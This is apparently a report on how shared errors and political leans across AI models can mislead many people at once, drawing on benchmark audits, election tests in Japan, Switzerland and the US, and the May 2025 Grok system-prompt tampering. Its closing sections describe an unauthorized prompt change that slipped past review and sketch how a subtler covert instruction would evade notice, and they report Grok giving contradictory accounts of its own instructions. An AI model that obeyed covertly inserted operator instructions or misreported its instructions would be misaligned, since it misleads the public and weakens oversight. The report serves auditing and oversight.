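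These models are now old, but a more recent test found the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between three Google models. The correlation between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones was only 0.07.

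### When one model marks another's work

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for grading the other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The inflation was largest for models from the grader's own company. Models more accurate than the grader lost points, because their right answers counted as wrong whenever the grader's answer was wrong.

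Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in models that marked written answers without a key. A large version of Alibaba's Qwen rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and Meta's much larger Llama 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, marked with a key, the small Qwen had scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent. Across nine markers, models received higher marks when their mistakes were similar to the marker's, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. Stopping models from marking their own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias.

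In the town with the tainted wells, a second assistant that had also learned the old legal limit would approve the first one's claim that the water is safe. The reporter would then probably be less inclined to call the regulator.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Legal questions are closer to what officials and citizens ask than most leaderboard questions are. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. That is very high for questions with three wrong options, but it isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent on Helm because it has no chance baseline and describes groups of failing models.

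Manrique and colleagues also tested the models' most popular answer, which was right 84.3 percent of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. They conclude that majority voting does not help, which is too strong. The models' average accuracy was about 75 percent, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so it would help someone who didn't know in advance which model was best. But shared errors made the vote much less useful than it could have been. Fifteen models with 75 percent accuracy and independent errors would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time.

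At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. This evidence is weak, because if 15 people who knew no law guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of the questions.

They also found that models group together by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. However, they based the groups on overall agreement, and accurate models agree mostly because they are right. Grouping the models only by their agreement on wrong answers might have produced different groups.

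*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a smaller audit with harder questions, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and the smallest Claude model both got 15 questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as the middle model on 10 of 14 shared errors, and as the largest on 6 of 12. The rate expected by chance, allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain options, ranged from 27 to 38 percent. With so few questions, the result for the largest model could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be.

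Ding also found that asking one model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to check its answer. On questions of this kind, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Some shared errors come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. A baseline that assumes all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen can't separate these two causes.

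*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which shares an author with Kim's paper, reanalysed the data from both leaderboards. It used the models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was and how tempting each option was, then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

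That doesn't prove the models are independent, because a mistake shared by every model makes a question look hard. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they seemed to share almost no errors beyond what difficulty explained, even though their designs and training data were probably similar. Adding other companies' models brought the correlation back. The paper concludes that the data can't show which explanation is right.

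Hossain and colleagues instead measured a question's difficulty by how often the small, downloadable models got it wrong. Adjusting for this left the average correlation among the leading models almost unchanged, at 0.47. So the shared errors were not simply on questions that weaker models also got wrong, although some questions may be difficult in ways that affect only strong models.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) took the questions that at least one of two models got wrong and measured the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. For X and Y, that share would be two out of five. They also calculated a separate baseline for each question from how often the other models in their study chose the same wrong answer. Pairs of models still shared more errors than these baselines predicted.

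Tieman and Markou mainly wanted to predict which pairs of models would fail together without testing them on questions with known answers. They collected about 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text with a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' replies compress much better together than separately, the replies share patterns. They also compressed scrambled copies of the replies to subtract the effect of merely using the same characters.

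Pairs with fewer patterns in common shared fewer errors on all ten later tests. After adjustment for chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the replies made almost no difference, so two assistants that express different ideas in conversation may still get the same facts wrong. The prediction is too weak to replace testing (rank correlation −0.22, after accounting for accuracy and meaning), but an auditor with twenty products and little money could use it to decide which pairs to test first.

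A shared wrong answer does the same damage to the parent in the town whether it comes from similar training or from a difficult question. The cause matters more to whoever has to fix it. The town needs better evidence if local reporters would make the same mistake from the same documents, but it needs to keep those reporters if they would get the answer right. An auditor can find out which is the case by giving people the same questions as the models.

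### The range of claims in answers

Models can also narrow what people learn without making errors, by repeating the same few facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues measured this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) with 27 models and 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

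They then calculated an effective number of distinct claims for each model and topic. A model that made 1,000 different claims equally often would score 1,000, but if a few of those claims dominated its answers, it would score much lower. For comparison, they did the same with the top 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. The search results averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621.

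Web search was therefore at least 18.7 percent more varied than the best model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but the correct figure is then about 16 percent.

Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This counts against the common prediction that AI models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. Retrieval also made answers more varied, especially on American topics, probably because the searches ran from the United States. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

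These scores measure how varied the claims are, whether or not they are true, so a model that added false claims to its answers would score higher. They also combine the answers to 200 versions of a question, although a voter usually reads one answer and few people read forty web pages. The finding is compatible with Kim's, since a newer model can mention more facts than its predecessor and still make the same mistakes as competing models.

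### From test questions to public affairs

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and some of the answer keys contain errors. These errors can make independent models look as if they fail together, and the effect is largest for the most accurate models.

Two models with completely independent errors could still appear to make the same mistakes on a test of 1,000 four-option questions if the answer key had 20 errors. If each model actually got 40 percent of the questions wrong, they would give the same answer on about 35 percent of the questions where both were marked wrong, close to the one third expected by chance. If each got only 2 percent wrong, they would give the same answer on about 96 percent of such questions, because on nearly all of them both models would be right and the key would be wrong. Faulty tests may therefore explain part of the link between accuracy and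 shared error.

Mistakes in answer keys are common enough to matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes how new tests copy questions from old ones along with their errors. In Ding's audit, all four models got the same six questions wrong, and on one of these they all chose D when the key had B. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among their weaker models, but this is less reassuring for models that are wrong only 8 percent of the time.

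An auditor could list every question on which all the models give the same answer and that answer differs from the answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) did this for three models on a test about images and found 134 such questions out of 1,500. A person then has to check each one, because the models may be right or may share a mistake. Assuming the models are right would hide the shared mistakes the auditor is looking for.

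Fixed answer options can also create errors that don't occur in ordinary answers. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that, apart from overall skill, the largest common pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, though it came mostly from one small model. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, shows which errors come from the format.

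In everyday use, models answer without a list of options, so two models have many more ways to differ. There is less evidence that they still share errors in this setting, but it is fairly consistent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities without giving them options. On four sets of questions, different models' errors had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60. Removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers in the answer key changed the average error by only about 5 percent, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found even stronger correlations in forecasts.

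How often models make the same mistake also depends on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied software components that models made up when writing code in the programming language Rust. Of the made-up modules, 55 percent came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of the other made-up items. The paper suggests that gaps in training data cause models to make up modules, while the other errors depend more on the task and model. By analogy, assistants might be more likely to give the same outdated legal limit than to misread a particular report in the same way.

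Written answers may also contain more errors for models to share. On the Colombian questions that required written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Models that did well on multiple choice also tended to write better answers. A multiple-choice test can therefore help rank assistants, but it greatly overstates their reliability.

Answering questions about current events can involve retrieval, which most of these tests leave out. The Colombian models had no web access, and nearly all of them failed some questions that depended on a recent court ruling or a document they had not seen. Search could have corrected those errors, but it could also introduce new ones if several assistants found the same misleading page. An auditor can separate the two effects by asking each question with search on and off. Shared errors that disappear when search is on probably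 came from training, while those that appear only when it is on probably came from the pages or from how the models read them.

None of these measures would catch the first failure in the town, where three summaries left out the solvent without stating anything false. To measure shared omissions, an auditor has to collect documents that each contain a fact a reader would want to know, then record which models' summaries omit it. If two models each omit the fact for 20 percent of the documents and their omissions are independent, both will omit it for about 4 percent. If both omit it for 15 percent, comparing the two summaries gives a reader little protection.

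## Comparing what different models tell voters

An auditor can count the mistakes that two models share on a question with a right answer, such as one about a legal limit, but "Who should I vote for?" has no right answer. If two models recommend the same party, they may both have matched the voter's views to the right party, or they may share a political lean. To tell which, an election test has to compare the models' advice with the parties' positions and with the advice the same models give to other voters.

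Several research groups compared what different models told voters in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In Japan, models from three rival companies recommended the same small party to left-leaning voters. In the American midterms, two models backed different candidates in more than nine out of ten races.

### Setting up an election test

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, used a design that an election authority could copy. They wrote short messages in Japanese from invented voters. Each message gave the voter's gender, region and type of area (urban or rural), and asked an AI model to search the web and choose one of eleven parties. Most messages also named the issue the voter cared about most and gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it, while the rest gave no opinion.

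The study's 36,300 "synthetic voter profiles" are 1,100 invented voters, counted once for each of 33 rounds of questions to five models in the last week of the campaign. Each voter has one of two opinions on one of 12 issues, or no opinion, which makes 25 conditions. Combining these with two genders, two types of area and 11 regions gives 1,100 voters.

Because every combination occurs equally often, the effect of an opinion is the difference between two recommendation rates. If a model recommends a party to 2 percent of voters who state no opinion and to 60 percent of otherwise identical voters who oppose nuclear power, the opinion raises the rate by 58 percentage points. Without the first group, an auditor couldn't tell whether the model was responding to the opinion or recommending that party to everyone.

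Miyazaki and Hall counted refusals as a separate outcome. GPT-5 Mini refused to name a party in 20 percent of its answers. It refused voters with right-leaning opinions slightly more often than those with left-leaning ones (21 versus 16 percent), a difference that deleting the refusals would have hidden.

Chatbots also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so random variation alone can make two models look different. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, dealt with this by asking every question twice under each setting. Suppose an auditor sends 100 invented voters to model A twice and gets the same party both times for 84 of them. If model B matches A's first answer for 80, B is almost as close to A as A is to itself and adds little as a second opinion. The chance baseline applies here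 too. If three parties hold a voter's position, random choices among them would match a third of the time.

A judge has to rate the slant of longer answers, which discuss candidates without choosing one. The Princeton researchers used two AI judges from different companies and didn't tell them whether an answer came from a personalised account. People still need to check some of the ratings. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* found that OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a judge, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

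The test should also include follow-up questions, because a model may give voting advice that wasn't in its first reply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who made her question to Claude more specific, asking for links to progressive groups and help with voting strategically. Claude then advised her to vote for Karen Bass for mayor.

Auditors should record the date, model version and settings for every answer. States United's *AI and Elections* found that Google's AI switched from written summaries to lists of links partway through its study, particularly for election questions. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) questioned models repeatedly through that campaign and released its data, so others can measure how much newer models have changed. An authority should test facts as well as advice,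 since ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that between 61 and 89 percent of answers were accurate and complete, depending on the model.

### Japan's left-leaning voters and the Communist Party

Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026 was hard for any adviser because the campaign lasted 13 days and the parties published their manifestos only days before the vote. Miyazaki and Hall studied the party vote, in which people choose a party instead of a candidate and so have little reason to abandon a small party they like.

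When the invented voters gave no opinion, the models did not share a leftward lean. GPT-4o Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party to between 41 and 50 percent of these voters, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly refused to choose. The Communist Party's share was between 0 and 7 percent.

Averaged over the 12 issues, a left-leaning opinion raised the share of recommendations for the Communist Party by 29 percentage points in GPT-4o Mini, 48 in Gemini, 53 in GPT-5 Mini and about 60 in both versions of Grok. The largest rises were in Grok, at 98 to 100 points for voters who wanted to ban corporate political donations and 97 to 98 points for those who opposed changing Japan's pacifist constitution. Gender, region and type of area made little difference.

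On every issue where these voters held a left-leaning position, at least one party besides the Communists held the same one, most often the Social Democrats and frequently Reiwa Shinsengumi, a newer left-wing party. On the constitution, where all three parties agreed, models choosing among them at random would have picked the Communists a third of the time. GPT-5 Mini picked them about 73 percent of the time and Grok about 99 percent, so both models must have recommended the Communists to at least about 72 percent of these voters.

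The pattern didn't hold on every issue. A left-leaning opinion on the consumption tax or on foreign workers barely moved any model towards the Communists. A left-leaning opinion on relations with China moved only GPT-5 Mini (by 60 points) and Gemini (by 42 points) towards them. That looks like a mistake, because the Communist Party had told the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that it neither favoured nor opposed closer ties, while the Social Democrats and one other party were clearly in favour. Models from two companies made the same apparent mistake, but OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini didn't.

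### Does the party's open newspaper explain it?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which news sources the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, on a free website whose articles look like those of any other news site. Japan's major newspapers have asked AI companies' crawlers not to access their sites. By their account, the models searched for news, found the party's paper and treated it as journalism.

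Some of the evidence supports them. The party's website was one of the most cited sources for GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. In a separate test, Miyazaki and Hall gave models 30 web addresses and asked whether each was news or public relations. The models classified newspapers and broadcasters almost perfectly but labelled some parties' pages as news. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that Akahata is hard to classify because it is both a party organ and a newspaper. Mislabelling a page also doesn't show that the model gave it more weight when choosing a party.

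If the party's website caused the pattern, the models that relied on it most should have shown the largest effect, and the effect should have shrunk when search was switched off. The table compares the four models that Miyazaki and Hall retested without search.

| Model | What its answers cited | Average rise in Communist recommendations | Effect with search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | No links in most answers | 29 points | As strong or slightly stronger |
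| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no links | 48 points | Much weaker |
| GPT-5 Mini | Party websites were the main source in 42 percent of answers | 53 points | Much weaker |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web only | National newspapers were the main source in 48 percent of answers | 60 points | As strong or slightly stronger |

Grok showed the largest effect, even though it relied mainly on national newspapers, especially the business daily Nikkei. It cited the Communist Party's site second most often, so the site could still have influenced it, but the effect didn't shrink when Grok couldn't search. The paper's supplement calls the link between left-leaning opinions and the Communist Party a "structural feature" of the models, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation in the abstract.

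More powerful models gave a similar result in March 2026. With search on, a left-leaning opinion raised Communist recommendations by 56 points in GPT-5.4, 46 in Grok 4.20 and 43 in Claude Opus 4.6. With search off, the figures were 60, 40 and 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no comparable figure because it refused nearly every question without search. Each comparison used only 100 voters per setting, and all the tests without search took place after the election. But that can hardly explain why switching search off made so little difference.

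Search therefore probably contributed to the effect in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while most of the other models had learned enough in training to produce it without searching. Stanford APARC's summary of the study, *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, states that the sources models can access drive the results, which is a firmer conclusion than the search-off tests support.

Training could produce the same pattern in several companies' models. The Communist Party has opposed changes to the constitution for decades, so the web holds far more text linking that position to it than to Reiwa, which was founded in 2019. The largest party left of centre, the Centrist Reform Coalition, was formed by a merger weeks before the election, too late for the models to have learned about it in training. Akahata's free articles may also have influenced training, if the companies' crawlers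 collected them years earlier. Removing the Communist Party's site from a model's search results and repeating the questions would measure the site's effect through search, but not any effect through training.

### How blocking crawlers can skew answers

Blocking can distort what models read, even if it doesn't explain most of the Japanese result. Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt that asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of their pages. In 2025, Japan's newspaper publishers' association called on AI companies to obey these files. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) reports that the newspapers Asahi and Nikkei have also sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million each.

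Suppose a search about a council election would normally find ten useful pages: five from newspapers, three from parties and two from other sources. If the newspapers block AI crawlers, five pages remain and the parties' share rises from 30 to 60 percent. The missing pages are the ones most likely to contradict the parties. Every assistant that obeys the block loses the same newspapers, so blocking can push several companies' products towards the same partisan pages.

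Publishers have good reason to block AI companies, since an assistant that summarises their articles can take their readers. Hall, a paid adviser to Meta, suggests that publishers license their articles to AI companies instead, and that election commissions publish the parties' positions in a form that software can read. Licensing could make products less alike if each company signs with different publishers. A free official record of positions would be more accurate than campaign pages, but any error in it would reach every product that used it.

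There is better evidence that blocking AI crawlers changes which sources an assistant cites than that it changes the assistant's advice. The BBC blocks them, and it appeared in no answers from ChatGPT or Gemini in IPPR's British test. In Japan, however, Grok cited Nikkei, Asahi and Yomiuri heavily, so blocking had not kept these major newspapers out of its answers. Licences offer a cleaner test, because an auditor can ask an assistant the same election questions shortly before and after it gains access to a newspaper.

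### Swiss voters' questionnaire and real referendums

Before Swiss elections, candidates answer a long questionnaire called Smartvote, and voters answer it to find candidates who agree with them. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave the questionnaire to 66 language models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. Nineteen leading models, each from a different family, agreed with one another 92.3 percent on average, compared with 88.6 percent for politicians from the same party.

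These percentages measure how close the models' answers were, not how often they were identical. Smartvote scores "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Barmettler squares the difference between two answers and averages over the questions, on a scale where 100 percent means complete agreement. A "yes" and a "rather yes" count as 94 percent agreement, and a "yes" and a "rather no" as 44 percent. On this scale, 92.3 percent corresponds to a typical difference of 28 points between two models' answers, compared with 34 points between two politicians from one party. The gap is modest but still surprising, since party colleagues chose to join the same party and the models came from competing companies.

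All 66 models were left of the parliamentary average, and Barmettler found no sign that their position depended on the country they came from, their release date or whether anyone could download them. He calls this a "diversity illusion". A newsroom that added a French and a Chinese model to its American one would hardly widen the range of opinions it got on this questionnaire.

The agreement largely disappeared when Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. In German, GPT-5.4 voted yes 23 times and Grok 4.20 only three times, so they must have disagreed on at least 20 proposals. Grok and France's Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias against change more than a political lean. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it would agree with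 in the referendums.

GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, but it may have learned some of those results in training, which complicates the comparison. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but few such votes were available. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing models on proposals before people vote on them.

The language of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral answered yes to 17 percent of the proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. Two Swiss neighbours could therefore get opposite advice from the same model by asking in different languages, while two rival models agreed in German. An election authority should run its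 test in every language its voters use.

### Different sources in the US midterms

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, measured what models read before answering. They asked five models the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the last 18 days before the November midterms, and recorded over 15,750 answers. They traced each answer from the model's search terms to the pages it found and the sources it cited.

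The models differed widely in what they searched for and which sources they cited. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, whereas GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. Each model also cited a different news outlet most often: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, the public broadcaster PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

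Most pairs of models shared less than 10 percent of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. This is reassuring about some faults, since a false page that only Claude found would not mislead GPT's users. But the overlap between models should be compared with the overlap between repeated answers from one model, which may also cite different pages. If two answers from GPT shared only 15 percent of their sources, an overlap of 10 percent between GPT and Claude would not be unusually low.

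Counting pages also misses cases where two pages carry the same report. Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles, so GPT could get an Associated Press report directly while Claude gets it through Yahoo, and it would count as two sources.

### Opposite candidates when forced to choose

Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, found the largest disagreement between models. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 percent of the races.

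Those two percentages almost determine the third. If every race has one Democrat and one Republican, models with these leans must agree in between 5 and 11 percent of races, regardless of the information they have about the candidates. A voter therefore learns almost nothing about a particular race from GPT's choice, because GPT would almost certainly have named the Democrat anyway. Grok's choice of a Democrat is more informative, because it was more likely when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

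Parikh also found that the models searched for different topics. GPT searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and it sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. Grok focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. It cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent.

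Parikh then repeated 30 races with search off. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. He concludes that GPT's lean is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from its search terms and sources. The sample is small, and Grok's refusals may only mean that it had too little information about the candidates, but its Republican lean clearly depended on search.

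The origin of Grok's search habits is less clear. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* notes that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These could be harmless technical instructions or could direct the model to certain topics or sources. Grok's maker didn't comment. Until someone can read the extra tokens, an auditor can't tell whether the lean comes from the model or from the operator's instructions, two factors that a dependency map lists in separate columns.

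OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the API, which developers use to build a model into their own products, with a prompt that demanded a choice. Most people use the consumer versions, and those of ChatGPT and Grok had both declined when Convovo asked them the same question. Princeton CITP's audit supports OpenAI's objection. In the last days of the campaign, 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts, and it recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

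Convovo's result is still relevant despite the objection. Parikh says simple changes to the prompt got the consumer apps to choose too, with largely the same results. A local newspaper that builds a voter guide on the API would also be using the version that chose Democrats, unless it added its own safeguards.

ChatGPT also became less cautious soon after the vote. The follow-up, Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), asked ChatGPT which candidate people in the same states should have chosen, given their main concern. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. Before the election, 78 percent of its answers to such questions cited Democracy Works, the voting-information service OpenAI had built into the product, but none did afterwards. Wording the questions in the past tense may explain some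 of the change, but OpenAI's arrangements for the election may have caused much of the earlier caution.

A model's lean can also change within a year or two. In *The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala*, Rowley (2024) asked five chatbots, including Grok, which presidential candidate had the right policies, and with one exception they chose Kamala Harris on every issue. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who rated models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing. These tests asked different questions from Convovo's, so they don't measure exactly how far Grok moved. But an authority that had relied on the 2025 result would have expected the wrong lean in 2026.

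### Why different sources can lead to the same answer

The American models retrieved different pages, and the Swiss study found that models from different companies express similar views. The same products can do both, because search is only one influence on an answer.

A model's answer may be fixed before it searches the web. GPT-6.1 Sol chose mostly Democrats with or without web search, and GPT-5.4 recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning Japanese voters in both cases. In such cases the search may add little more than supporting links. Two models with the same lean could give the same advice while citing entirely different newspapers, and a voter who checked their sources would think two separate investigations had agreed.

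The pages may also carry the same information. If every local outlet in the town with the tainted wells had copied the utility's press release, assistants could cite different outlets and still give the same reassurance.

Finally, models may agree because the question has few possible answers. A model can describe a Senate race in thousands of ways but usually has only two main candidates to choose from. One model might choose the Democrat because of a page about healthcare and another because of a page about abortion. A count of their choices would show perfect agreement even though their reasons were independent.

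An auditor can tell these explanations apart by giving each model the pages the other one found. If the models then swap recommendations, the difference comes from the search. If each model still gives its original recommendation, the difference probably comes from training or the operator's instructions.

### One slant for each model's users

The Democratic lean of one model and the Republican lean of another in Convovo's result would cancel out overall only if the two models had equally large audiences and influenced them equally. Their audiences appear to be far from equal. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, by the marketing company Evertune, reports that 70 to 85 percent of the people who asked chatbots about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Evertune's panel may not represent the public, but Pew's surveys also found more than five times as many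 American adults using ChatGPT as Grok.

Equal audiences wouldn't solve the problem either, because most voters would ask only one model and wouldn't see the average of the two. If a thousand people in a district asked the API version of GPT to recommend a candidate, it would recommend the Democrat to nearly all of them. They might not follow the advice, but they couldn't discover the model's lean by comparing answers with one another, because nearly all of them would have the same answer from the same source.

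Princeton CITP found that when the consumer version of ChatGPT could draw on its memory of a user, its answers moved towards that user's party, though only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. This personalisation makes the answers people get less alike, but it gives them slightly more of what they already believe, which doesn't help someone whose view is wrong.

People may also choose a model because they like its politics. Rozado (2025) warns in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that a political lean shared by every model could make opinion more uniform, while opposed leans could divide the public between assistants that confirm what each side already thinks. In the second case, a national survey of models would look balanced, but people on each side would still rely on a source that tended to leave them all missing the same facts as others on their side.

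Two models that disagree help a voter who consults both. When Grok names one candidate and GPT the other, the voter can see that the choice depends on something the models weigh differently, and can ask what it is. But this works only for subjects that at least one of the models raises. GPT searched mainly for information on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. If neither searched for a candidate's record on drinking water, the parent in the town could compare two opposed recommendations and find nothing about the wells in either.

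## Finding the faults that could reach many people at once

The shared errors and leanings measured so far come mostly from how companies train their models and which pages the models find. But a single fault can change the answers millions of people get, sometimes within minutes. It can come from an operator's instructions, the pages an assistant searches, the text a developer trains on, the computers that run a product, or an aim a model acquires in training. An election authority preparing for such faults needs to know who could cause each one, how many products it would reach, how it would show up, and how fast someone could reverse it.

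### Grok's changed instructions, 14 May 2025

The best-documented fault in an operator's instructions affected Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X.

On 13 May 2025, Musk shared a post about a street in South Africa lined with white crosses, each supposedly for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that users asked Grok whether this was true. Grok replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race.

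At about 3:15 the next morning, California time, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. That day Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white people, in unrelated answers. Users had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player earned and what happened in a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. When people pointed out that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, first documented the behaviour, and CNBC and Gizmodo then reproduced it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The fault lasted several hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

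On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI published an explanation that evening. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported it by 9:50 p.m. in California, less than 43 hours after the change. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have staff monitor the answers day and night. By 21 May, The Decoder found that Grok was again using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

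xAI didn't name the person responsible. Gizmodo suspects Musk but admits that it has no proof, and adds that employees might have acted on their own to please him. As heise notes, xAI also didn't explain how someone could get such access without anyone noticing at first. For an auditor, the person's identity matters less than the fact that the company's safeguards let the change through.

xAI says the change affected only the Grok bot on X, so it reached far fewer products than a fault in a base model could. But the bot posts its replies in public, where people who never asked it anything can read them. The Decoder reports that X appears to have deleted many of the replies afterwards. Deleting replies protects later readers but removes evidence of how many people saw them. An auditor who wants a record of such an incident has to save answers as they appear.

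### What a subtler instruction would look like

People noticed the change quickly because it was crude. Anyone who asked about baseball could tell that an answer about South African farmers was wrong, even if they knew nothing about South Africa.

A subtler instruction would have applied only to questions about South Africa. It might have made Grok treat official figures on farm murders as unreliable and give campaigners' figures equal space. People asking about other subjects, such as baseball, would have seen nothing odd. Anyone who asked about farm murders would have received a fluent answer with links and had little reason to doubt it.

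The changed prompt reportedly instructed Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". The Decoder suggests that Grok's answer about the Holocaust came from applying this instruction to a subject its author hadn't intended, which may make it a real example of such a fault. However, the evidence for that wording is a copy of the prompt that Grok itself produced, and Grok gave contradictory answers about its instructions. Some users were told that it had been instructed to treat the claim of "white genocide" in South Africa as real, but when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, it answered no. Asking a chatbot about its instructions is therefore a poor way to find out what they are.

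An earlier change to Grok was harder to spot. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and answers that left out the two names looked complete to readers who weren't expecting them. According to Engadget, one of xAI's founders blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

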